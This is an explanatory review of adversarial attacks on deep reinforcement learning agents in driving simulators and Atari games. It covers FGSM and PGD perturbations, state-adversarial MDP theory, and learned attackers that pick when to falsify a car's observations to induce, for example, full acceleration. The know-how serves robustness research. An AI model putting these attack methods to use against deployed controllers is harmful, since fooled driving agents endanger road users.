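# Why adversarial robustness matters for deep reinforcement learning agents that drive and play games

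## The argument for guarantees and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions in sequence. The program, or *agent*, repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action, and training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the action. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, list games, robotics, energy management and driving among its uses.

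A very small, carefully chosen change to a neural network's input can often change its output. *Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep working under such changes, and it matters more in some uses than in others. Many researchers hold that an agent whose decisions affect safety needs a mathematical guarantee of robustness, because good average performance is not enough. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), for instance, call the use of neural networks in safety-critical work dangerous without formal guarantees in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This view rests on several claims, some better supported than others.

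### A left turn as a decision problem

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, trained agents in the traffic simulator SUMO to make an unprotected left turn, which means turning through crossing traffic at a junction without signals. This task includes everything that the terms of reinforcement learning need to describe.

The *state* is the true position and motion of every vehicle. The *observation* is what the agent receives, here 26 quantities. Two are the speed and direction of the agent's own car, and the other 24 give the distance, bearing, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres. At each time step the agent chooses an *action*, a number between −1 and 1, which the simulator multiplies by 7.6 m/s² to get the car's acceleration or braking. The *reward* for the step is the car's speed as a fraction of its 15 m/s maximum, minus 1 if the car has collided.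 An *episode* is one attempt at the turn and lasts at most 30 steps.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ, the *discount factor*, lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that maps an observation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. A car halfway across an empty junction is in a high-value state. If a truck enters its path, the value drops at once, although the car has not yet lost any reward.

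This reward also begins to show why average performance is a poor measure of safety. In a collision, the car loses one point, as much as it gains from a single step at full speed, plus whatever it would have earned in the rest of the episode. Over 100 test episodes with no attack, an agent that Fan and colleagues trained with a method meant for safe driving collided twice and averaged 26.05 points. An agent trained with TD3, a general-purpose algorithm, collided twenty times, ten times as often, but its average score of 25.58 was less than 2% lower.

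### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make image classifiers fail by changing pictures so slightly that people hardly notice. They called the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. A policy network closely resembles a classifier because it also turns an input into a choice.

Researchers set a limit, written ε (epsilon), on the distance between the true input and the altered one, and they measure distance in more than one way. Under the largest-change measure, no single number in the input may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. The Euclidean measure instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If each of the 26 quantities in the left-turn observation changed by ε, the largest change would be ε and the Euclidean change about 5.1ε. A single ε makes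 sense for pictures because all pixels share one scale. A driving observation mixes metres, metres per second and angles, so Everett and colleagues give each quantity its own limit. The *perturbation set* contains all the false observations within the limits, and the adversary may choose any of them.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced one of the two standard methods for searching that set, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The loss L measures the network's error, and its gradient ∇ₓL is how fast the loss changes as each input number increases. FGSM computes this gradient, then moves every input number by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

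*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) recommends projected gradient descent (PGD) as a stronger test than FGSM. PGD repeats the FGSM step many times at a smaller size, and after each step it moves the result back into the perturbation set if it falls outside. It needs one gradient calculation per step, while FGSM needs only one in total.

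An attacker can try to make an agent take a particular wrong action. Fan and colleagues trained a second network to choose when to attack and which action to induce, and used FGSM or PGD to construct the false observation.

### The five premises

Authors tend to compress the case for guarantees into a few lines of an introduction. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. Learned agents make decisions on which safety depends.
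2. Small changes to an observation can change an agent's actions.
3. In a sequence of decisions, one changed action can cause harm that later correct actions cannot undo.
4. Such changes can arise in practice, from an attacker or from sensor error.
5. Testing on sampled inputs cannot rule them out.

The conclusion is that such agents need a guarantee covering every perturbation in a stated set.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim. Schott and colleagues name autonomous driving and medical diagnosis as fields where a misled agent would be dangerous. But researchers can train agents to drive in simulators even if no vehicle on a public road uses one, so the premise needs evidence about products in use.

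Premise 2 is the least controversial of the five. Schott and colleagues trace the finding for agents to 2017 experiments on deep Q-networks, agents that estimate each action's return and take the one with the highest estimate. The experiments used attacks taken more or less unchanged from image classification.

Agents differ from classifiers on premise 3. A classifier's mistake does not affect which picture it sees next, whereas an agent's action, as Everett and colleagues point out, changes the system and therefore everything the agent later observes and the rewards it earns. One of the comparisons that Fan and colleagues ran tests this premise on its own. They left the observations alone and overrode the agent's action at a few chosen moments. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, crashed in all 100 episodes, after an average of 1.59 overridden actions, compared with 10 of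 100 episodes without interference. The agent had correct information and full control of the car at all other steps, but it still could not recover. The task was a left turn, which leaves little room for recovery, and recovering on an empty motorway may well be easier.

Premise 4 covers two different cases. One involves an attacker, who could tamper with the data inside the vehicle but doesn't have to. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (2021) describes how an object fixed to the ground can mislead a driving agent towards a state the attacker has chosen, even if the attacker has no access to the sensor data.

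In the other scenario, the sensor errors are accidental. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from GPS coordinates. The coordinates are slightly off, and the car hits a wall because its policy doesn't allow for the error. Here "adversary" just means the worst error the sensor could make.

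Sensor error is a weaker argument for worst-case guarantees than attackers are, because random errors seldom do as much damage as errors an attacker chooses. A guarantee against sensor error makes most sense where the error is systematic (a receiver that is wrong by the same two metres every time) or where a crash would be so harmful that even a small chance of one matters. Elsewhere, a long test with realistic noise would provide much of the same reassurance.

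### How much a test without failures proves

Premise 5 turns the other four into a case for proofs, and it rests partly on simple arithmetic. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the probability that it gets through n independent test episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives very nearly 3/n. So if an agent completes n episodes without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes the same rule for side effects that no participant in a trial had.

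One of the agents in the left-turn experiment, trained with an algorithm called SAC, had no collisions in 100 episodes. Its failure rate in that traffic is therefore probably below 3%, but that limit is far too high to be reassuring for a car.

Showing that a vehicle is as safe as society expects drivers to be takes an enormous number of trials. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Fleets can now cover distances of this order. *The Safest Driver on the Road Isn’t Human*, by the technology lobby group NetChoice, reports that the robotaxi company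 Waymo has driven 220.6 million miles with no human driver. But the formula assumes that the system stays the same throughout, and a company that keeps improving its software is not testing one fixed system.

With enough time and money, testers can cover the necessary mileage, but the 3/n bound still applies only to the failure rate under the *test distribution*, meaning the traffic, weather and sensor noise from which they drew their trials. The SAC agent's clean record came from medium-density traffic. In lighter traffic, an SAC agent collided in 12% of episodes without any attack. Fan and colleagues do not state whether they retrained it for the new conditions. If they did not, a modest change in traffic raised the collision rate to four times the limit that the clean record seemed to establish.

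An adversary does not draw from the test distribution, so the 3% bound, though correct, does not apply to episodes under attack. In medium traffic, Fan and colleagues let an adversary falsify some of the agent's observations. The agent, which had never collided before, collided in 88 of 100 episodes under FGSM, with an average of 2.7 falsified observations per episode, and in 98 under PGD, with an average of 3.4.

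Evidence from image classifiers suggests that a tester who adds random noise to observations is unlikely to find the dangerous ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits by adding random noise to the images, with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The network made no errors. Changes chosen to cause errors made it wrong every time, though they averaged only 0.058. Random noise of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on just 5% of the images.

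Goodfellow and colleagues use a weighted sum to explain why chosen changes have more effect than random ones. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by εmn. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and if the weights are of equal size, the typical shift is only εm√n. The chosen change therefore shifts the total 28 times as far as a typical random one for a digit image of 784 pixels, and about five times as far for a driving observation of 26 numbers. By this reasoning, agents that drive from camera images are more vulnerable than agents that receive a short list of measurements.

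The sum is right for a single unit, but it may not explain how whole networks behave. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The measurements of Szegedy and colleagues do not depend on whether the explanation is correct.

Testing with attacks instead of random samples is much better, but it still falls short of proof, because nobody can be certain that an attack has found the worst input in the set. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the resulting losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They take this as a sign that PGD searches well, but concede that isolated, much worse points could still exist. Attacks can therefore show that a network is vulnerable, but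 not that it is robust. This is why the argument concludes that a guarantee is needed. Mądry and colleagues use that word to mean a low loss for every perturbation in the set, including those that no one has tried. A proof of such a property for a particular network is called a *certificate*.

Someone who accepts all five premises can still resist the conclusion on two grounds. First, a guarantee covers only its stated set, and an object on the road may change part of a camera image far more than any small ε allows. Second, the guarantee does not have to concern the network. Schott and colleagues describe *safety shields*, separate components that block an unsafe action and replace it with a safe one. A fragile agent behind a sound shield might be acceptable, provided that the shield does not depend on the same falsified observations. Schott and colleagues consider such methods suitable where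 engineers know the uncertainties in advance and can measure them easily, conditions that a busy junction hardly meets.

### False observations and hostile opponents

Zhang and colleagues formalise the attacks described so far, which change only what the agent observes, as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The adversary replaces each observation with another from the perturbation set, while the true state evolves as before. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from a two-player game, in which both sides observe the true state and the opponent's moves change it.

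In traffic, a perturbed observation would show an oncoming car forty metres away when it is twenty metres away. With a *hostile opponent*, the car is where it appears to be, but its driver does whatever will make the agent go wrong. The two can overlap. Everett and colleagues cite an experiment in which a second agent that could use physical force learned to distract its victim visually.

A guarantee has to cover different things for perturbed observations and for adversarial opponents. Perturbations have a natural limit, ε, and a proof can cover everything within it. An opponent may play any legal move, so a proof has to cover every legal way of playing. In both cases, sampling only estimates performance under the conditions sampled. A program's win rate against ordinary opponents, for example, doesn't measure how well it would do against someone who deliberately searches for a way to make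 it lose.

Losing at Go or Pong harms nobody, but games are practical to study. Their scores are exact. Pong's runs from −21 to +21, so there is little doubt about the effect of an attack that takes an agent from one end to the other. Researchers can repeat a match thousands of times at low cost and without danger. The rules define in advance what an opponent may do, which removes the suspicion that an attack was unrealistic. The best programs also play far better than any human, so their defeats can't be blamed on poor training. However, games have no bearing on premise 1 and little on premise 4, since a Go program receives the exact position of every stone and has no sensors to deceive.

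Other kinds of evidence have to fill those gaps. Only information about vehicles in use can settle premise 1. Attacks in simulators bear on premises 2 and 3, and matches against Go programs bear on premise 3 and on the hope that a strong enough agent will also be robust. Theory shows what false observations can do to a whole sequence of decisions, and whether a best defence exists. Premise 4 needs physical tests, and also measurements of what attacks cost, because a possible attack may never happen if it is too expensive. Experiments on defences test premise 5 most directly, because each defence that passed its designers' tests and then failed against a new attack shows that the testing missed something. Certificates bear on the conclusion, since demanding guarantees makes sense only if someone can supply them for agents of useful size.

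## Theory of decisions made in sequence under false observations

A car that steers by a false position ends up somewhere it should not be, and may then receive another false position at the next step. The theory concerns how much harm such errors can do over a sequence of decisions, and whether any policy withstands them better than all others.

### The state-adversarial model

An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a, s′), a discount factor γ and transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s.

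The SA-MDP of Zhang and colleagues adds an adversary, written as a function ν, and the perturbation set B(s). One step runs as follows:

1. The world is in state s.
2. The adversary shows the agent a false state ν(s), which must lie in B(s).
3. The agent draws an action a from π(·|ν(s)).
4. The world moves to s′ with probability p(s′|s, a), which depends on the true s.

Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and does not change over time. Many published attacks fit this description because they use only the current input and a network with fixed weights. The limit B(s) matters just as much, because without it the adversary could show the agent the same picture at every step, giving it no information about the true state.

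The standard model of imperfect sensors is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which each true state produces each observation with a fixed probability. For example, a receiver that errs two metres to the left or right with equal probability fits this model. A worst-case adversary chooses its false observations according to the policy, so no single set of probabilities describes its behaviour when the policy changes. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that once the adversary's behaviour is fixed, the agent's problem is an ordinary POMDP. Solving an SA-MDP therefore means finding a policy that does well in a family of POMDPs, one for every adversary that B(s) permits.

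### The strongest adversary against a fixed policy

Suppose the policy is settled and only the adversary still has a choice. The lowest value it can force from state s, written Ṽ(s), satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

The false state ŝ appears only in the policy, while the rewards and transitions depend on the true state s. The minimum is outside the sum over actions, so the adversary chooses what the agent observes but cannot control which action a stochastic policy then samples.

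Zhang and colleagues prove that this equation can be solved by iteration. The method starts with a guess of zero for every state. Each sweep computes the right-hand side from the current guess and uses the results as the next guess, which multiplies the largest remaining error by γ or less. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the error is at most 100 at the start and below 0.01 after 917 sweeps.

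For a small problem, we can calculate the worst-case performance of a given policy, but each sweep of the calculation has to try every false observation in every state. An agent that plays a video game from a greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 inputs. Even if the adversary could only raise or lower each pixel by one grey level or leave it unchanged, there would be 3^7056 possible images for each true one, a number with more than 3,300 digits.

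### Three states and no best policy

Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one, even in a tiny problem. Zhang and colleagues construct a world of three states, S1, S2 and S3, where the agent can either stay or move to the next state, with S3 leading back to S1. The agent earns one point for moving out of S1, one point for each step it stays in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. With true observations and γ at 0.99, the best policy moves out of S1 and stays in S2 or S3, which gives the maximum value of 100 from every state.

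If the adversary can show the agent any state in place of the true one, it can show S2 when the agent is in S1, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When the agent is in S2 or S3, the adversary shows it S1, so it moves on and earns nothing. The policy that is best without an adversary now has a value of zero in every state. An agent that tosses a coin at every step ignores its observations, so it still earns half a point per step on average, for a value of 50.

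The table gives the value of several policies against the strongest adversary. The first four rows are Zhang and colleagues' results, and the last two follow from the same equations.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
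| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one, but here no deterministic policy matches the coin from every state. Of the eight deterministic policies, six stay after some observations and move on after others, so the adversary can reduce their reward to zero with the trick just described. Always moving on is worse than the coin from every state. Always staying is better from S2 and S3 but earns nothing from S1. Randomness helps because the adversary knows the policy but cannot know which action it will draw next.

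No random policy is optimal either. An optimal policy usually means one that is at least as good as every other policy from every state. Always staying achieves a value of 100 from S2 and S3, so an optimal policy must too. It must therefore stay with certainty when shown S2 or S3, and also when shown S1, because the adversary can show S1 to an agent that is in S2. Only the policy of always staying does this, and it earns zero from S1, where the coin-flip policy earns 50. So no optimal policy exists among those that are *stationary* (the same at every time step) and *Markovian* (dependent only on the current observation).

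This result reflects a trade-off between states, shown in the last rows of the table, that disappears once someone specifies where episodes begin. With finitely many states and actions, some policy then achieves the highest worst-case value from that starting point. If episodes are equally likely to start in any of the three states, the best policy is to always stay, which gives an average value of 66.7. The designers still cannot recover the lost third of the value.

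Memory also changes what the agent can achieve. An agent that remembers its last reward can stay until a step earns nothing, move on once, and stay from then on. This policy is worth 99 from S1 and 100 from the other two states, whatever the adversary shows, because the agent can learn from the reward what the false observation hides. Outside training, an agent may receive no reward signal, but Zhang and colleagues name policies that use the history of an episode as a way forward.

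### How much value a changed action can cost

Even without an optimal policy, designers can limit the damage to the one they have. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss by how much false observations change the agent's action probabilities:

max over s of [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max over s and ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ))

where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

V is the value with true observations. D is the *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If an agent brakes with probability 0.90 on the true observation and 0.85 on a false one, and otherwise accelerates, the distance is 0.05. The proof treats the deceived agent as a second policy and applies an existing bound on the difference in value between two similar policies. Zhang and colleagues also use the resulting bound to derive a training penalty for policies whose action probabilities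 change when observations are perturbed.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 and the highest possible value is 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance is below about 0.005, which means that no permitted false observation can shift any action's probability by more than about half a percentage point. With the same rewards and γ = 0.9, α is 182, the highest possible value is 10, and the threshold is about 0.055. For a deterministic policy the distance is always 0 or 1, so the bound is useless if even one permitted false observation changes an action.

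The threshold is roughly (1 − γ)/2. Since 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count, an agent that looks ten times as far ahead needs action probabilities ten times as steady for the bound to give a meaningful guarantee. The bound is an upper limit that has to hold for every task, including those where mistakes do the most damage, so the agent's actual loss need not be ten times as large.

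Two simple tasks show how widely the loss can vary. In both, the agent always picks the right action on true observations and picks it with probability 99.5% on false ones, a distance of 0.005. In the first task, each right action earns one point and a single wrong action ends all further reward. At γ = 0.99, the agent's value falls from 100 to 66.6, whereas the bound would allow a loss of 99. At γ = 0.9, the value falls from 10 to about 9.5, a loss of under 5%. In the second task, a wrong action loses only that step's point, and the loss at γ = 0.99 is half a point out of 100. A long horizon can therefore greatly amplify a small weakness, but only where mistakes are hard to undo. In the left-turn experiment of Fan and colleagues, fewer than two overridden actions per episode were enough to cause a crash, which makes that experiment close to the first task.

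### The adversary's problem is easier than the agent's

Once the victim stops learning, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment, so the adversary's task is itself an MDP. The states are the true states, and the actions are the false observations the adversary can show. If it shows ŝ in state s, the environment moves to s′ with probability Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s, a), and the adversary receives the negative of the victim's reward. The proof keeps the adversary inside the perturbation set by penalizing any observation outside it so heavily that choosing one is never optimal.

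Known results about MDPs now apply to the adversary. Under mild conditions, a strongest adversary exists, is strongest from every state at once, and can be deterministic. The agent in the three-state world has none of these guarantees.

An attacker can therefore use reinforcement learning against the agent. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a second network that receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation, which the program then clips to fit the perturbation set. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients, but it must train for many episodes against a frozen copy of the victim, with access to the true states and the victim's rewards. In four simulated locomotion tasks, the learned adversary did more damage than the five other attacks in the comparison. It only approximates the strongest adversary, however, so the victim's worst-case return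 may be lower than its return under a learned attack.

Finding the agent's best policy against a fixed adversary is harder. In a two-player game with a fixed opponent, the agent observes the true state, so it faces an ordinary MDP. When the adversary falsifies observations, the agent faces a POMDP instead, and its best policy usually depends on everything it has observed and done so far.

The same paper illustrates both sides with a small grid world, where the agent has to reach a target and avoid traps while an adversary may shift its observed position by one cell. These shifts repeatedly drive the agent into a trap when it follows the policy that is best without an adversary. That policy is stored as an exact table, so the failures can't come from neural network error. Zhang and colleagues therefore separate errors in the network from *intrinsic weakness* in the policy, which even a perfect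 network would reproduce. They then used a POMDP solver to compute a controller with eight memory states, which almost eliminated the adversary's effect. But the solver computed that controller against one particular adversary, and a new adversary could be trained against it. Exact solvers are also limited to problems far smaller than those of deep reinforcement learning, so for larger tasks the researchers used recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next.

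### Errors that persist from one step to the next

In the basic model, a position error can jump from two metres left to two metres right in one step, which real errors seldom do. *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) adds a limit on how fast the error may change. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, its size may not exceed ε, and the size of pₜ₊₁ − pₜ may not exceed a second limit, ε̄. In most of the paper's experiments, ε̄ is a fifth of ε. With ε at two metres, the error can change by at most 40 centimetres per step, so it needs at least ten steps to move from one extreme to the other. Once ε̄ reaches 2ε, the second limit has no effect, because two perturbations of size at most ε cannot differ by more than 2ε.

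The adversary's choices now depend on its previous perturbation as well as on the current state, but its task is still an MDP if the state includes that perturbation. *Robust MDPs*, in which an adversary alters the transitions while the agent sees the true state, are similar. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that when such a model counts the adversary's deviations over time, the best policy may choose different actions on two visits to the same state. Besides the current state, the policy needs to track only the number of deviations so far.

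Memory is more useful to the agent when errors change slowly. Each observed position may be wrong by two metres, but the change between two successive positions is wrong by at most 40 centimetres, so the agent can estimate its own movement far better than its location. An agent that reacts only to the latest observation doesn't get this benefit.

An uncoupled adversary can produce any sequence of errors that a coupled adversary with the same ε can. Coupling therefore cannot worsen the true worst case for a fixed policy that reacts only to the current observation. Liang and colleagues nevertheless report that coupled attacks can be stronger in practice, and they suggest that good attacks are easier to find when there are fewer choices. If so, the uncoupled adversaries that researchers train do not reach the worst case, so robustness scores based on them do not measure it.

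Liang and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game with incomplete information and prove that their training method approaches an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. This is consistent with the three-state result because an equilibrium may mix several policies and concerns the expected outcome of the game, not the value from every state at once. The proof requires episodes of limited length and a fixed number of discrete actions, but the experiments used simulated robots with continuous actions.

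A miscalibrated sensor makes the same error at every step, while other errors may vary with the history. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) consider both kinds and calculate how far the observation probabilities can stray before a finished policy's value drops below a chosen threshold. Their algorithm takes at most exponential time for constant errors but only polynomial time for varying ones, where the adversary can choose separately for each memory state of the controller. Constant errors are a special case of varying ones, so an engineer can run the faster calculation and get a tolerance that is safe for both. The method has handled problems with tens of thousands of states, which is large for exact analysis but very small compared with the number of possible camera images.

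### When a robust optimal policy does exist

The adversary in the three-state world can make any state look like any other. Real perturbation sets are usually much smaller, and the difficulty may disappear if the set is small enough. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that every false state in B(s) has the same best action as the true state s. A policy that is optimal without an adversary then takes the best action whichever false state the adversary shows. It loses nothing to the adversary, so it is also the optimal robust policy, and it is deterministic and stationary.

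The theorem follows almost immediately from the assumption, so the dispute is about how often the assumption holds. Suppose a car should brake if the gap ahead is below 20 metres and continue if it is above, and its sensor can be wrong by up to one metre. If the true gap is 30 metres, every possible reading leads the car to continue, but if it is 19.5 metres, a reading of 20.5 makes the car continue when it should brake. Li and colleagues prove that, apart from a negligible set, the exceptional states where the assumption fails all lie within ε of a state where two actions tie for best or where the optimal values jump. They estimate that the exceptional states' share of the state space shrinks roughly as ε^d, where d is the number of quantities in the state, so for images the share would be practically zero.

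That estimate looks too favourable. It applies when ties occur at isolated points, but where braking is best in one region and continuing is best in the next, the ties form a boundary between them. The states near a boundary form a layer whose volume shrinks only in proportion to ε. In the braking example, the layer runs from 19 to 21 metres, however many other quantities the car observes. Cars also pass through such layers routinely, since approaching a junction means crossing from "continue" to "brake" or back.

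Whether this matters depends on how much harm a wrong choice does near the boundary between two actions. If values change smoothly, the two actions are worth almost the same there, and one mistake does little harm, although an adversary may be able to repeat it. If braking slightly too late means a collision, the harm is large however thin the layer around the boundary is. The smoothness assumption is therefore most plausible for tasks that tolerate small delays, and least plausible for some of the decisions that motivate the demand for guarantees.

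In a longer version of the work, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) build the assumption into the model by restricting the adversary to false states that share the true state's best action. An optimal robust policy then always exists, but a real attacker need not obey the restriction. Li and colleagues argue that the difference between their model and the SA-MDP is negligible in complex environments, but this again depends on how rare the exceptional states are.

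If ordinary optimal policies are already robust in many tasks, the fragility of trained agents needs another explanation. The 2024 paper traces it to errors in the network's estimates of the optimal action values. Training usually reduces the average error, which can be tiny even if the error is large in very narrow spikes. If every state has a spike within ε, an adversary can nearly always find a false observation that triggers a bad action, although an agent with true observations would almost never encounter a spike. Li and colleagues construct an MDP in which this happens. In the same MDP, limiting the largest error leaves only states near the decision boundary vulnerable.

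They tested the idea on four Atari games by training agents on an approximation of the largest error. In RoadRunner, their agent averaged about 49,500 points without an attack and 48,050 under the more damaging of two attacks that could change each pixel by one grey level. An agent can therefore be robust and still score highly in at least some games at that very small ε. The grid world's intrinsic weakness is different because the best action there changes from one cell to its neighbour.

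### Why training may miss a policy that exists

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (December 2025), Li, Lv and colleagues accept that optimality and robustness coincide in theory and ask why training so rarely achieves both. They compared ordinary policy training with training against the strongest adversary in four simulated locomotion tasks. Without attacks, adversarial training reduced the return by 32% to 72%. In a task with a four-legged robot, the return fell from 5,381 to 1,709. Under the worst of six attacks, however, the robust agent scored 1,648, while the ordinary agent dropped to −3,107.

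Their explanation is that both methods improve the policy in small steps and stop where no small change helps, even if a better policy exists elsewhere. A strong adversary adds many stopping points where the agent is robust but earns little reward. Li and colleagues prove that this can happen in an MDP with two states and two actions. Measured from the lowest possible value, the policy reached by adversarial training there has less than half the value of the ordinary one.

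The low returns in the locomotion results could reflect a poor search, a real conflict between the goals, or both. A conflict is plausible because these robots' actions are continuous forces, and the best force normally changes a little with every change in the robot's position. Hardly any false state then has exactly the same best action as the true one, so the assumption behind the existence theorem fails almost everywhere. But Li and colleagues also report that a method that adjusts the adversary's strength during training consistently outperforms standard adversarial training, which suggests that poor search causes at least part of the loss.

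### Attacks that leave no good policy to find

An optimal policy can still perform badly. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Lu, Lai and Xu, 2025) studies an attack during training that causes even the best-informed victim a loss. The victim does not know which of several sets of transition probabilities governs the world. The attacker picks a false set at random and presents it throughout training. The choice is random because a victim who knew the attacker's method could work out the true set if the false one were a fixed function of it. With a well-chosen random rule, the victim's observations may contain no information about the true set.

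In one example, a commander sends out drones to probe whether an enemy has strong air defences, and the odds beforehand are 50:50. The enemy tosses a coin to decide whether to display strong defences or none throughout the probing phase, regardless of what it really has. The odds are still 50:50 afterwards, even if the commander knows that the enemy tossed a coin.

To turn this into a lower bound, Lu and colleagues assume that each possible world has its own optimal policy and that using any other policy incurs a loss greater than c. If the best possible guess about the true world is wrong with probability Pₑ, the expected loss is at least c · Pₑ. In the drone example Pₑ is one half, so the expected loss is at least c/2 for every defence. In general, an inequality from information theory gives a lower bound on Pₑ, which rises as the observations carry less information about the true world.

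False observations are one way to carry out the attack. The attacker chooses a random relabelling of the states and applies it to everything the victim observes during training. Ten states already allow 3,628,800 relabellings.

Zhang and colleagues' adversary did not need to randomise, because its victim was fixed and could not respond. In Lu and colleagues' setting, the victim knows the attacker's method and adapts to it, so the attacker has to randomise, just as the agent does in the three-state world. Whether the name "invincible" is accurate depends on the attacker's power, though. The attacker has a budget for the average cost of its changes, and a small budget may leave the observations informative. A relabelling that can swap any two states is also a far larger change than a sensor error of two metres or one grey level per pixel.

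## Attack experiments in simulators

The first attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents were in Atari games, which the agents play from images of the screen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used FGSM to alter every frame in four games played by agents trained with three algorithms. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the agent's return by half or more. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), a study of Pong, likewise reports that very small changes easily fool an agent.

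On a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level. Huang and colleagues note that 8-bit versions of the altered frames are indistinguishable from the originals. The agents look extremely fragile because such a small change affects them, but rounding to 8 bits would erase the attack. An attacker therefore has to write the altered numbers straight into the network's input, after the last step that stores the picture as an ordinary image.

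### Choosing the moment

Many moments in a game hardly matter. Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. They measured this by the gap between the agent's preference for its best action and for its worst:

c(s) = max over a of π(a|s) − min over a of π(a|s)

The attacker alters the observation only if c(s), the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities, exceeds a threshold. While the ball in Pong is moving away, an agent might give its three moves probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, a gap of 0.03. Just before the ball reaches the paddle, when a wrong move loses the point, the probabilities might be 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, a gap of 0.95.

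In five Atari games, Lin and colleagues attacked an average of 25% of the steps and reduced the agents' reward as much as attacking every step did. They also combined a model that predicts future frames with a planner to lead the agent to a state the attacker chose. This worked more than 70% of the time within 40 steps, but only in three of the five games.

The gap measures how strongly the agent prefers one action, which is only a rough guide to how much harm a wrong action would do. An agent may be almost certain about a choice between two moves of nearly equal value. A deterministic policy has a gap of 1 in every state, so the rule cannot pick out any moment to attack. Later attackers often compare the actions' estimated values instead of their probabilities. This is a better guide to harm, but it still requires a list of actions to compare, and a car's acceleration can take any value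 in a range. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which proposes a timing method for continuous control, criticises earlier methods as heuristics without theoretical principles. Fan and colleagues add that someone has to design and tune the thresholds for each new task. Their left-turn experiment replaces the threshold with a second learned policy.

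### When to attack and what to induce

At each step of the left turn, the adversary receives the same 26 quantities as the victim, the acceleration that the victim is about to choose, and the number of attacks it has left. It outputs two numbers. The attack goes ahead if one of them is zero or higher. The other is a target acceleration for the victim. FGSM or PGD then searches within the limit ε for a false observation that makes the victim choose this target. For example, if the victim is about to brake for a crossing vehicle, the adversary may set the target to full acceleration.

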